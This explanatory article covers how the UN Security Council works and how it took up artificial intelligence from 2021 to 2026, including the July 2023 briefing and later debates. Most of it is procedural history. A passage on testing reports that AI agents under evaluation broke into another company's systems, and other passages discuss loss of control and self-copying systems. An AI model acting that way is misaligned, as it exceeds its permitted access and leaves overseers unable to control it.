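# The UN Security Council and artificial intelligence

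## What is the Security Council, and how does it take up a new subject?

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body that acts for all UN member states on international peace and security. It can send peacekeepers, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Most of its work concerns particular conflicts, but it also meets on general themes such as terrorism, climate and the protection of civilians. In July 2023 it added artificial intelligence to these themes. Its members have since heard from scientists and company heads and debated the subject among themselves, but they have not adopted a resolution or presidential statement devoted to it. This is partly for political reasons and partly because of the Council's rules, which determine who can start a discussion, who can stop one, and what a discussion can produce.

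### Members and powers

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with some regard to geographical spread, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. An elected member that wants the Council to take up AI therefore has two years to press for it.

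Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining peace, and in Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council can use its strongest measures, sanctions and force, only after it has found at least a threat to the peace under Article 39.

The Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace and security. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and nobody has a veto, may discuss them too. But outside the UN's internal affairs it mostly recommends, and under Article 12 it may not make a recommendation on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. The Assembly has been more active than the Council on AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists an Assembly resolution of December 2024 on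 military AI and another of August 2025 that set the terms for a forty-member Scientific Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly can create institutions like these with every state taking part, but it cannot order an unwilling state to do anything about its AI systems.

### How the votes count

Each Council member has one vote, and every decision needs nine votes in favour. A decision on a substantive matter also fails if any permanent member votes against it. For these decisions, the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) explains that the Council has long treated a permanent member's abstention, or even its absence, as concurrence, although the Charter's wording seems to require all five to vote in favour.

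Take an imaginary draft resolution on AI. If all ten elected members vote for it and all five permanent members abstain, it passes. If fourteen members vote for it and one permanent member votes against, it fails. If eight vote for it, it fails whatever the permanent members do. Real votes have come close to each of these cases:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
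| Resolution 2774 on Ukraine, February 2025 | 10 | 0 | 5, including France and the UK | Adopted |
| Draft on Gaza by the ten elected members, June 2025 | 14 | 1 (US) | 0 | Vetoed |
| Draft on the Palestinian question, December 2014 | 8 | 2 (US, Australia) | 5, including the UK | Failed for want of nine votes |
| Agenda item on North Korea, December 2014 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 | Carried, as a procedural vote |

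The source for the two votes of 2025 is Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On the Palestinian draft, The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that accompanies the standard book on the subject, points out that the American "no" was not a veto, because a veto stops a draft that would otherwise have passed. A draft can pass even when most of the permanent members abstain, as Resolution 2504 did in 2020, when only one of them voted for it and the other four abstained.

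Counts of vetoes understate the permanent members' power to block drafts. Diplomats speak of a "hidden" or "pocket" veto when a sponsor never brings a draft to a vote because a permanent member has threatened to block it, or because everyone assumes it would. The handbook notes that these cases do not appear in the statistics. The absence of vetoes on a subject is therefore poor evidence that the permanent members would have let a draft pass.

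The North Korean vote follows a different rule, the one for procedural matters. Nine of the fifteen votes are enough, and a permanent member's "no" counts the same as any other member's. In the UN's early years, members disagreed over which matters were procedural and sometimes held a preliminary vote to decide. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) describes how practice gradually settled the question, so that decisions on whether to put an item on the agenda, hold a meeting or invite a speaker are now all accepted as procedural.

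### Getting a subject before the Council

The Council opens every formal meeting by adopting the agenda, which usually takes a few seconds. If a member objects to the subject, the president puts the agenda to a vote.

In December 2014 ten Council members wrote to the president asking for a meeting on human rights in North Korea, after a UN commission of inquiry had described murder, enslavement and a vast system of prison camps there. The UN's press account, *Security Council, in Divided Vote, Puts Democratic People's Republic of Korea's Situation*, gives the arguments on both sides. China's representative objected that the Council was not the forum for human rights and that the extra attention would hamper its work for peace on the Korean peninsula. Russia agreed that the matter belonged elsewhere. Australia replied that violations on such a scale threatened to destabilise the region. The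 Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two and held the meeting that afternoon. Argentina voted in favour, although its representative said the subject was outside the Council's mandate and asked that the exception set no precedent. The Council nevertheless voted to put the subject on its agenda again in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2024.

The ten had won a hearing, but a resolution on North Korean human rights would still have needed China and Russia to vote for it or abstain.

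The same rule prevents a permanent member from forcing a meeting on colleagues who do not want it. In March 2024 Russia requested a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and got three votes; it tried again three days later and got six. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws (2025) count 32 such votes, nineteen of them over the agenda. None of the 32 concerned AI, and no members asked for a vote to stop the early AI meetings, whatever doubts they had.

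Members usually introduce a new theme without such a fight, through the presidency, which rotates monthly in English alphabetical order. The president plans the month's programme in consultation with the other fourteen members and usually adds a meeting or two on a subject of its choice. With fifteen members taking turns, an elected member holds the presidency once or twice in its term. Any UN member may also bring a dispute to the Council, and the Secretary-General may raise any matter that he thinks threatens the peace.

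The United Kingdom used its presidency to introduce AI as a subject. At the start of the month, Security Council Report listed the planned meeting in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) and expected no outcome from it. On 14 July the British ambassador wrote to the Secretary-General to announce a briefing on 18 July. The UN published the letter with a concept note attached. The verbatim record of the 18 July meeting shows that the Council adopted the agenda without a vote and turned straight to AI.

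### What kind of meeting, and what comes out of it

The Council's guide to its working methods, the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), sorts public meetings by who may speak. At a briefing, invited speakers address the Council and its members respond. At an open debate, UN members outside the Council may also ask to speak. Both are formal meetings with a public record, and neither can proceed if an objection blocks its agenda.

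The informal formats rank below these. One is the informal interactive dialogue, a closed conversation between the Council and, usually, senior officials from the countries or organisations concerned. The president chairs it, all fifteen members attend, and Security Council Report's *Informal Interactive Dialogue* notes that nobody keeps a record.

An Arria-formula meeting has the fewest requirements. One member can call it without the agreement of the rest, invite anyone, and open it to the public. Other members may stay away. The format is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. In 1992 he wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian priest, but no existing format allowed it, so he invited them for coffee in the delegates' lounge. Opponents cannot vote an Arria-formula meeting down, because the rules on procedural votes cover only formal meetings. In March 2018 a proposal for a formal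 briefing on human rights in Syria received eight of the nine votes it needed, and the UN's human rights chief gave his speech at an Arria-formula meeting straight afterwards.

No meeting binds anyone, however grand its format. Obligations can come only from a text, and the texts differ in a way that newcomers tend to find backwards:

| Text | Agreement needed | Force | Issued in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
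| Resolution | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Formal decision; can bind all UN members | 44 |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Formal decision; normally states a shared position | 8 |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | Not a formal decision; binds nobody | 34 |

A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution but needs wider agreement. Any of the fifteen members, including the elected ones, can block a statement, while a resolution can pass despite several abstentions. According to Security Council Report, 61.4 percent of the 44 resolutions adopted in 2025 were unanimous, so seventeen passed without full support. Those seventeen texts could hardly have been adopted as presidential statements. A sponsor that gives up on a resolution and seeks a statement instead, hoping it will pass more easily, may therefore only give more members the power to block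 it.

Not every resolution is binding. The handbook's rule of thumb is that "decides" creates an obligation and "calls upon" makes a recommendation, so one resolution may contain both obligations and recommendations. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took a more careful approach in 1971, when it held that whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances.

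The Council now issues fewer of all three kinds of text. In 2025 it adopted its fewest resolutions since 1991. It issued eight presidential statements that year, down from an average of 22 a year between 2011 and 2020. Press statements have also fallen from their average of about 88 a year between 2013 and 2022. The Council took up AI when its members were finding it hard to agree on many other subjects.

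### The item under which AI is discussed

The formal heading of the July 2023 meeting was "Maintenance of international peace and security", with "artificial intelligence" only as a sub-item. The Council first used this standing agenda item in June 2007, under Belgium's presidency, for a meeting on natural resources and conflict. Sievers and Daws (2022), in *Use of the 'umbrella' item 'Maintenance of international peace and security'*, explain that each new theme had been getting its own item, which then stayed for years on the official list of matters before the Council, often without a second meeting. Members agreed informally to keep separate items for the themes they discussed most regularly, such as small arms, terrorism, and women and peace and security, and to put nearly everything else under the general heading. The Council has used it for meetings on cybersecurity, pandemics and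 climate.

Sievers and Daws add in a companion article, *How the Security Council uses the "umbrella" agenda item*, that a general heading also helps when a subject is too sensitive for members to agree on a specific title, or when nobody yet knows how deeply the Council will become involved. In 2023, nobody yet knew how deeply the Council would become involved in AI. The subject was also somewhat sensitive, since some members prefer to leave it to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

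The Council can legally act on a subject that has no agenda item of its own. When it took up Libya in 2011, it began under the general heading "Peace and security in Africa" and created "The situation in Libya" only when it was ready to impose a flight ban and authorise force. Mali followed the same pattern a year later, moving from a general heading to its own item when the Council decided to act. If AI ever gets its own item, that will be a sign that members have agreed to do something about it, or at least to keep discussing it. Until then, each meeting on AI depends on some government wanting to hold it.

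### Four terms from the AI side

Speakers in the Council use "AI" for anything from a chatbot to a missile guidance system, and several of their disagreements depend on which of these they mean.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that is frontier AI one year may be unremarkable two years later.

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as searching the web, writing and running programs, or sending messages, with little human direction between steps.

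*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm.

*Lethal autonomous weapons* are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They don't need frontier AI, since fairly simple software can match a sensor reading to a target. Governments were discussing them in a UN expert group from 2016, years before the Council's first meeting on AI.

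## What happened at the first debate, in July 2023?

China raised AI with Council members two years before Britain did, though only informally. On 17 May 2021, while it held the presidency, China convened an online Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Kenya and Mexico, then elected members, co-organised it, and Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates helped. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), the organisers had AI, digital technology, biotechnology and material technology in mind. They asked how peacekeepers could use such tools, how to keep terrorists from abusing them, and how to narrow the gap between countries with and without them.

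The plan surprised diplomats, according to *China's Agenda for May* (2021), a preview by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. China usually tries to limit the number of themes, such as climate and human rights, on the Council's agenda. Roberts, in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, saw no real contradiction, since China believes that governments should write the rules for new technology and the Council is a body of governments. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, chaired the meeting. China Daily reported that he wanted the UN to explore a framework for governing these technologies.

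More than 40 states sent representatives, according to *China proposes solutions to develop and govern emerging technologies* (2021), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Russia did not take part. Roberts describes three disagreements. Belarus wanted states to have the exclusive right to make digital policy, while many others wanted companies, researchers and civil society involved. Countries with less advanced technology feared an arms race in which a few powers would in effect set the rules for weapons that only they had. Members also disagreed about what counted as a danger. Some spoke mainly of weapons and extremists, others also of surveillance, censorship and biased algorithms. They agreed that AI and drones could help peacekeepers, and that the Council would return to the subject.

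### Why Britain called a formal meeting

Britain was already working on AI policy when it held the Council's presidency in July 2023. Its government had published a white paper on regulation in March, and on 7 June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the Council meeting as part of a wider British campaign on AI, and the government advertised the meeting and the summit in the same press release. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, said in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that he wanted a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how countries could work together to promote its safe use.

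A Council briefing suited the campaign because Britain did not have to negotiate a text. It also let Britain get the views of China, Russia and several African and Latin American governments on the record before announcing a date for the summit.

In the concept note for the meeting, Woodward (2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*) gave members three questions to prepare. How could they promote the safe and responsible development of AI? How could the UN use AI in its own peace work, and what precautions would that need? How could the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts worse? She did not ask whether AI might amount to a threat to the peace, or what the Council might order if it did. Her suggestions for the Council's role were mild: it could promote useful applications, give experts a platform, affirm the importance of cooperation,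 and take account of AI in resolutions on other subjects.

Britain was blunter about the dangers, listing biological risks, cyberattacks and the design of weapons of mass destruction. It also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. It noted that many leading experts had warned that more general AI systems, not yet developed, could endanger humanity.

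### Cleverly's four principles

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting on 18 July. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that the meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes. Three invited briefers spoke first, and then all fifteen members spoke.

Speaking for Britain, Cleverly said that AI could strengthen or upset the strategic balance between states, and that it raised moral questions about who answers for lethal decisions on the battlefield. It might help governments and armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, but it might also help others stop them. He then set out four principles, which he called "irreducible":

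- AI should be *open*, by which he meant that it should support freedom and democracy.
- It should be *responsible*, and so consistent with human rights and the rule of law.
- It should be *secure*: safe and predictable by design, with protection for property rights, privacy and national security.
- It should be *resilient*, so that the public can trust it and critical systems stay protected.

These were a statement of British policy, and Cleverly did not ask the Council to endorse them. Agreement would have been hard, because Zhang wanted each country to govern AI in line with its own national conditions, which left little room for a common commitment to democracy. The demand for predictability was also a problem, because a company founder had told the Council minutes earlier that nobody understood these systems well enough to predict them.

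### Guterres on why AI is hard to govern

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken first. He gave three reasons why governing AI would be complicated (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

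The argument about traces is strongest for finished models, since anyone who holds a copy can pass it on. It is weaker for building new ones, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a file. The next speaker told the Council that building the most advanced systems takes sophisticated computers, large pools of data and a great deal of capital, and that companies were the ones that had them.

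Guterres welcomed calls from some states for a new UN body on AI, and named three existing organisations as inspiration: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He seems to have wanted to combine elements of all three. The new body would gather expertise that governments lacked, help countries benefit from AI, and run whatever monitoring and governance mechanisms states agreed on. As a first step he was convening an advisory board, which was to report on the options by the end of 2023.

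He also called on states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. He wanted common rules on military AI more generally and on the use of AI in counter-terrorism, and he urged states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

Almost all of this was for UN member states as a whole to decide, and Guterres pointed to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for 2024, as the occasion for doing so. He asked the Council itself for "leadership" towards transparency, accountability and oversight of AI, but did not propose anything for it to adopt.

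### Clark's case for testing

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, began by describing how quickly AI had advanced over the previous decade. Ten years earlier, researchers at DeepMind in England had taught a system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders. By 2023, developers were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated dogfights and to stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors. Companies had built most of these systems and would probably continue to do so, but Clark told the Council that governments could not leave AI development to them alone.

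He saw two sources of danger, misuse and unpredictability. Misuse was a danger because useful abilities come with harmful ones. For example, a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. The systems were unpredictable because developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users kept discovering abilities nobody had planned, and faults might not show up until after release. He thought the situation was more fragile because only a handful of companies made the systems.

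Clark then compared AI to a kind of labour that anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that AI systems should be tested before being trusted with critical work, as employers and armies test people. At the time there were no standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing frontier AI for misuse or safety. Governments therefore struggled to hold developers to account, and the companies knew more about their products than any regulator did. Clark argued that without sound tests, regulation would start from grand ideas that nobody could check, and companies might end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them.

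Clark deserves credit for pointing out his own industry's advantage over the governments he was addressing. However, one of the two dangers he described is a stronger argument for testing than the other. A test can show whether a system will help someone design a pathogen, if the tester knows to check for this. Tests are much less effective against abilities that nobody has thought of and faults that appear only in use, which is what Clark meant by unpredictability. Testing can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

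### Yi Zeng on unintelligent machines and extinction

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences speaking in a personal capacity, was more critical of the technology and more pessimistic about where it might lead. He described existing systems, including the newest chatbots, as information-processing tools that seem intelligent but understand nothing. He thought it irresponsible for them to say "I think" when there is no "I" in them. For the same reason, he would not trust them with decisions. He said they should not choose who lives or dies, and that diplomats should not let them negotiate with other countries because they might exploit human weaknesses such as distrust.

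Yi also insisted that human control over weapons must be effective in practice. An operator given more information than a person can take in may control a weapon in name only.

He then warned that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. His near-term argument is consistent with calling current systems unintelligent, because it rests on their lack of understanding. A system might learn to exploit human weaknesses without understanding what a human is or what death is, so nothing in it would hold it back. In the long term, he worried that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would have no practical reason to protect humanity. He said it might take decades to find a solution to that. He did not explain how today's tools would make the large step from exploiting people's weaknesses to killing everyone.

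He proposed that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security. He argued that experts would find it easier than diplomats to agree on scientific questions, and could then help members make decisions. The group would also have kept the Council working on the subject from one presidency to the next. None of the fifteen members took up the idea in their speeches, though many had presumably come with a prepared text. It was the only suggestion from a briefer that the Council could have carried out by itself.

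### Ideas for the Council's own use of AI

Members also discussed AI as a tool for the UN. Brazil's ambassador read out the opening paragraph of his statement, then said that ChatGPT had written it and that it contained some "conceptual imprecisions". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the Council that only humans had written his statement.

Japan went furthest in proposing uses of AI for the Council itself. Its minister, Takei, suggested using it to make the Council's decision-making and working methods more efficient and transparent, though he did not say how. He also wanted to use AI to warn of conflicts early, check whether states were carrying out sanctions, and counter false stories about peace operations.

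The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was developing a prototype analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre, to explore how AI could help protect civilians and peacekeepers. The Swiss ambassador, Baeriswyl, said her delegation had already used AI for a Council debate during Switzerland's presidency. She wanted the Council to actively monitor AI as a possible threat to peace, but to follow the General Assembly's lead on legal questions.

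Sharaf, speaking for the United Arab Emirates, proposed using AI to detect terrorist activity as it happens and to forecast how climate change might affect security. He added that AI could reduce the risk of blaming the wrong party for an attack. That would be valuable in a crisis if governments trusted the analysis, but they might not trust a rival's AI system. Sharaf wanted agreed rules soon, but not rigid ones that would hold back innovation in emerging economies.

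Ecuador's ambassador made perhaps the most usable point. The Council had already backed new technology for peacekeepers in Resolution 2518 of 2020 and a presidential statement of May 2021, and he argued that this support must include AI. Ghana's representative linked AI-assisted surveys of Libyans to Libya's improved place in a 2022 peace ranking. This was more than he could show, because many other things can affect a country's ranking.

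Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Brazil cautioned against treating AI mainly as a security matter, and Ghana wanted principles to come from the UN's whole membership. Mozambique raised the possibility of a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

### What became of the proposals

The meeting closed at 12.15 p.m. with thanks to the speakers. The Council adopted no text and assigned no follow-up work.

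Britain held its summit in November 2023 at Bletchley, where participating governments issued a declaration on AI safety. Security Council Report reports that further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, all outside the UN. The disagreement over the Council's proper role was still unresolved in September 2025.

The General Assembly's Scientific Panel fulfils part of Guterres's request for a new UN body. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that it published preliminary findings on 1 July, days before governments, companies and academics gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Of the three organisations that Guterres named, the Panel most resembles the Intergovernmental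 Panel on Climate Change. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect anyone, so there is still no UN body to run the monitoring he asked for in 2023.

In the Council, Guterres asked states to conclude negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026, a deadline they will miss. On 21 November 2026 a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The talks ran by consensus, so any one country could block a stronger result, and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) understates the delay, because it gives 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations rather than concluding them.

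Three years later, the industry was still asking governments for shared tests, as Clark had. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a Council meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman called for common international standards for measuring what frontier AI can do. Dario Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

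There is no public sign that the Council ever set up Yi's working group. The closest equivalent may be an informal interactive dialogue on AI that members held on 2 September 2026. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* mentions it. On the Council's own use of AI, researchers were still asking in March 2026 whether it was "wired for purpose" (Security Council Report, *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026).

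## How did the Council's discussion develop between late 2023 and 2025?

Albania and the United Arab Emirates were the next governments to raise AI with Council members, and they chose a narrower subject than Britain had. On 19 December 2023, less than two weeks before their terms as elected members ended, they convened an Arria-formula meeting on how AI spreads hate speech and false information, and whether it could also help stop them. By September 2025, Council members had held one more Arria-formula meeting and two formal meetings on AI, all on broader themes.

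### Hate speech and false information

Albania and the Emirates could build on Resolution 2686, which the Emirates and Britain wrote and the Council adopted in June 2023. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), the resolution recognises that hate speech, racism and extremism can help to start, worsen and restart conflicts. Members had therefore already accepted that hate speech was a matter for the Council, and the organisers only needed to show that AI made it worse.

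They asked participants five questions in their concept note, which Security Council Report has put online. What tools should the Council use to assess AI's disruptive power, in general and in particular countries? How could AI promote tolerance and help women and young people take part in peacemaking? What would prevent AI-enabled incitement in armed conflict without breaking international law? How could AI help peace operations communicate with the public? And how could governments keep generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, from destroying trust among diplomats and within communities?

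Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, told the meeting that anyone could now mass-produce convincing falsehoods at very little cost and with little human effort. According to the UN's account of her briefing, the number of AI-generated news sites running with little or no human oversight had grown from 49 in May to nearly 600, and more than 70 percent of peacekeepers who answered a recent survey said that false information severely hampered their work. The site count shows how much AI was producing, but not how many people read or believed it. The survey covered false information from every source, so it does not show that AI had made the peacekeepers' problem worse. Fleming asked developers to put safety and human rights ahead of profit.

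The other two briefers were Rahaf Harfoush, who sat on Guterres's advisory board on AI, and Jennifer Woodard, whose company researched how to use AI against online harm. Ferit Hoxha, the Albanian ambassador, thought AI might do better than human moderators, whose work had proved faulty and expensive. AI could flag hate speech as it appeared, but it could also silence legitimate speech or repeat existing prejudices. Council members also found this difficult, and they disagreed over how to fight false information without damaging freedom of expression.

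The organisers planned to circulate a summary as a Council document. In his closing remarks, published by the Albanian Mission to the UN (2023), Hoxha called for AI-powered measures against online hate, provided that people remained part of the process, but made no specific proposal to the Council.

### Blinken's meeting in December 2024

The General Assembly did far more about AI over the following year than the Council did. It adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping countries build their AI skills in July. In September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Guterres's advisory board had recommended both, along with a global AI fund and a network for training and skills, but not a new agency for the time being. Security Council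 Report notes that the board thought governments might need a body with verification and enforcement powers if the risks grew.

The Council itself issued a presidential statement on 21 October 2024, written by Switzerland, in which members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically. The statement covers science and technology in general and contains no commitments specific to AI.

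Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired the Council's second formal meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, a month before he left office. The American concept note contained four main questions, none of which mentioned the Security Council. How could the international community ensure responsible development and use of AI? How could it govern AI in a way that served peace and narrowed digital divides? What more could states do to identify and reduce the risks, without creating a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation and deny developing countries the benefits? What safeguards did military AI need?

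Blinken wanted a larger role for the Council. According to the official record, *9821st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2024), he told members that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and must now adapt to AI. He wanted it to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He also asked members to condemn malicious use of AI by anyone, but he offered no draft for them to adopt.

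Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, called the concept note "quite entertaining". He took it to mean that the Americans wanted a system of AI governance that would exempt some states and industries. He added that the Summit of the Future had already laid out the UN's machinery for AI, which did not include the Council. Slovenia's representative disagreed, arguing that the Council could complement the Assembly by dealing with AI risks within its existing work on particular countries and themes.

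France similarly suggested that the Council consider AI in its peacekeeping work and use it to monitor sanctions. Guyana urged members to look for ways to advance the recommendations made that day. Britain was already writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department, and Switzerland had helped build a tool for searching and analysing the records of ten Council meetings. None of this would have required much agreement, but other proposals went well beyond what the Council normally does. Algeria and Mozambique wanted binding international rules on military AI, and Ecuador raised the possibility of an international regulator for the physical products that AI depends on.

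The meeting ended after two and a quarter hours without a text.

### LeCun and Li on who controls AI

Both of Blinken's invited experts thought that too few people controlled AI, but they proposed different remedies.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected people to soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and said that many governments could not accept a handful of companies controlling their citizens' "digital diet". He proposed open-source foundation models instead. A foundation model is a large general-purpose system that developers adapt to particular uses, and an open-source one is free for anyone to download and change. He wanted data centres around the world to train such a model together, on material from every language and culture.

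LeCun asked governments to collect the cultural material and provide supercomputers in several regions, and to harmonise their regulations so that these did not obstruct open-source models. The request about regulation also suited his employer, Meta, which gives away a family of models called Llama. By LeCun's count, users had downloaded these models 650 million times since mid-2023. He told the Council that, historically, infrastructure software always ends up open-source, citing the internet and mobile networks. This was an overstatement, since mobile networks still run on a good deal of proprietary software.

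Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it. The United States had begun a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power and government data, and she thought the world needed something similar. She also proposed a multilateral research institute, a network of hubs in which countries would pool their experts and equipment.

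Li's institute would have set global norms for AI "rooted in democratic values", and would have faced the same problem as Cleverly's principles the year before. At the meeting where Li proposed it, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong objected to technological barriers based on ideological differences and to rules written by a small number of countries.

The two experts, LeCun and Li, did not ask the Council for a decision. Supercomputers, research budgets and company regulation are matters for governments, and they could mainly hope for the attention of the ministers in the room.

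### The idea of a yearly session

Greece, which joined the Council in January 2025, wanted something more practical. On 4 April it convened an Arria-formula meeting with France and South Korea, and Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored it. The summary published in the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea* centres on the question of what the UN, including the Council, could do in response to national and international initiatives on responsible AI. The organisers were particularly interested in regulation and in keeping military AI out of the wrong hands.

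The Greek briefer, Mastrogeorgiou, who worked on long-term planning for his government, proposed an international observatory to monitor the risks of AI, research hubs on safety and ethics, and regular forums for officials and companies. Charlotte Scaddan, a UN adviser on the reliability of information, returned to the subject discussed in December 2023 and described a problem that can arise without malicious actors. People increasingly rely on AI tools to understand the world, but these tools often fail to separate sound science from nonsense. She thought this could contribute to distrust of all information, which is dangerous in unstable countries.

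Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, suggested that the Council hold one session a year on developments in AI and what they mean for peace and security. She pointed out that the Council already did this for other subjects. Her proposal would have required less of members than the working group Yi Zeng had suggested in 2023, because it didn't need a new body. It was also a procedural matter, so no member could veto it.

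One Council member, which Security Council Report does not name, suggested that the whole Council could review new technologies periodically, as some of its committees have had instructions to do. Another member insisted on respect for state sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

The Council has since come close to meeting on AI every year, with sessions in September 2025 and September 2026, but it has not committed to doing so.

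### South Korea opens the debate to everyone

South Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025, when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. It used the occasion to hold the first open debate on AI, which South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired on 24 September. South Korea had hosted summits on AI safety and on military AI in 2024, and in December of that year its ambassador had told the Council that AI could become a threat by escaping human control as well as through misuse.

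In *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, Cha (2025) asked four questions. How could states use AI for peace and guide its development? How could the Council help ensure responsible use of AI in peace processes, conflict prevention and early warning? Which risks of misuse were most urgent, and how could the Council address them with its "tools and mandates"? How could the Council support work on AI elsewhere? Three of the four concern the Council directly, which was a considerable change from the American questions of the year before. However, Cha did not ask what the Council should do about AI that nobody had deliberately misused.

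The debate was the first formal Council meeting on AI at which countries outside the Council could speak, though they had been able to do so at the Arria-formula meetings. They still had no vote. Cha asked speakers to keep to three minutes and encouraged groups of countries to share a statement. Even so, the debate took three sittings. The first lasted just over three hours, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript. The third lasted about fifty minutes, enough for some fifteen delegations at three minutes each. (The UN's video library dates this last sitting to 25 September in *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).) In December 2024 the Council had heard eighteen speakers: Guterres, two experts and its own fifteen members.

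The larger audience made some of the most specific suggestions the Council had yet heard. The United Nations transcript of the second sitting opens with António Costa, the president of the European Council, followed by ministers from several regions. Guatemala's foreign minister said the Council could consider setting three red lines for AI development: systems that repeatedly improve themselves, systems that copy themselves without human involvement, and systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction.

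Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, saw three roles for the Council. He said it should explore how AI could help in its own work, and give states a place to exchange experience and build confidence in one another. He also wanted it to take a broader view of threats to peace, because an incident involving AI could lead two governments to misread each other and slide into conflict, and the Council might then have to coordinate the response. This is a more modest role than Guatemala's and probably a more realistic one. The Council is used to responding to crises between states, while a limit on self-improving AI would require members to agree on what counts as self-improvement and who would check.

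Latvia, which was about to join the Council, promised to keep pressing the issue. But the American delegate rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, according to Klare (2025) in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Nine months earlier, Blinken had spoken of enforcing norms. The Council adopted no text.

### LeCun and Bengio on the risks

South Korea had invited Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. They addressed the Council within nine months of each other and gave very different advice about where those methods might lead.

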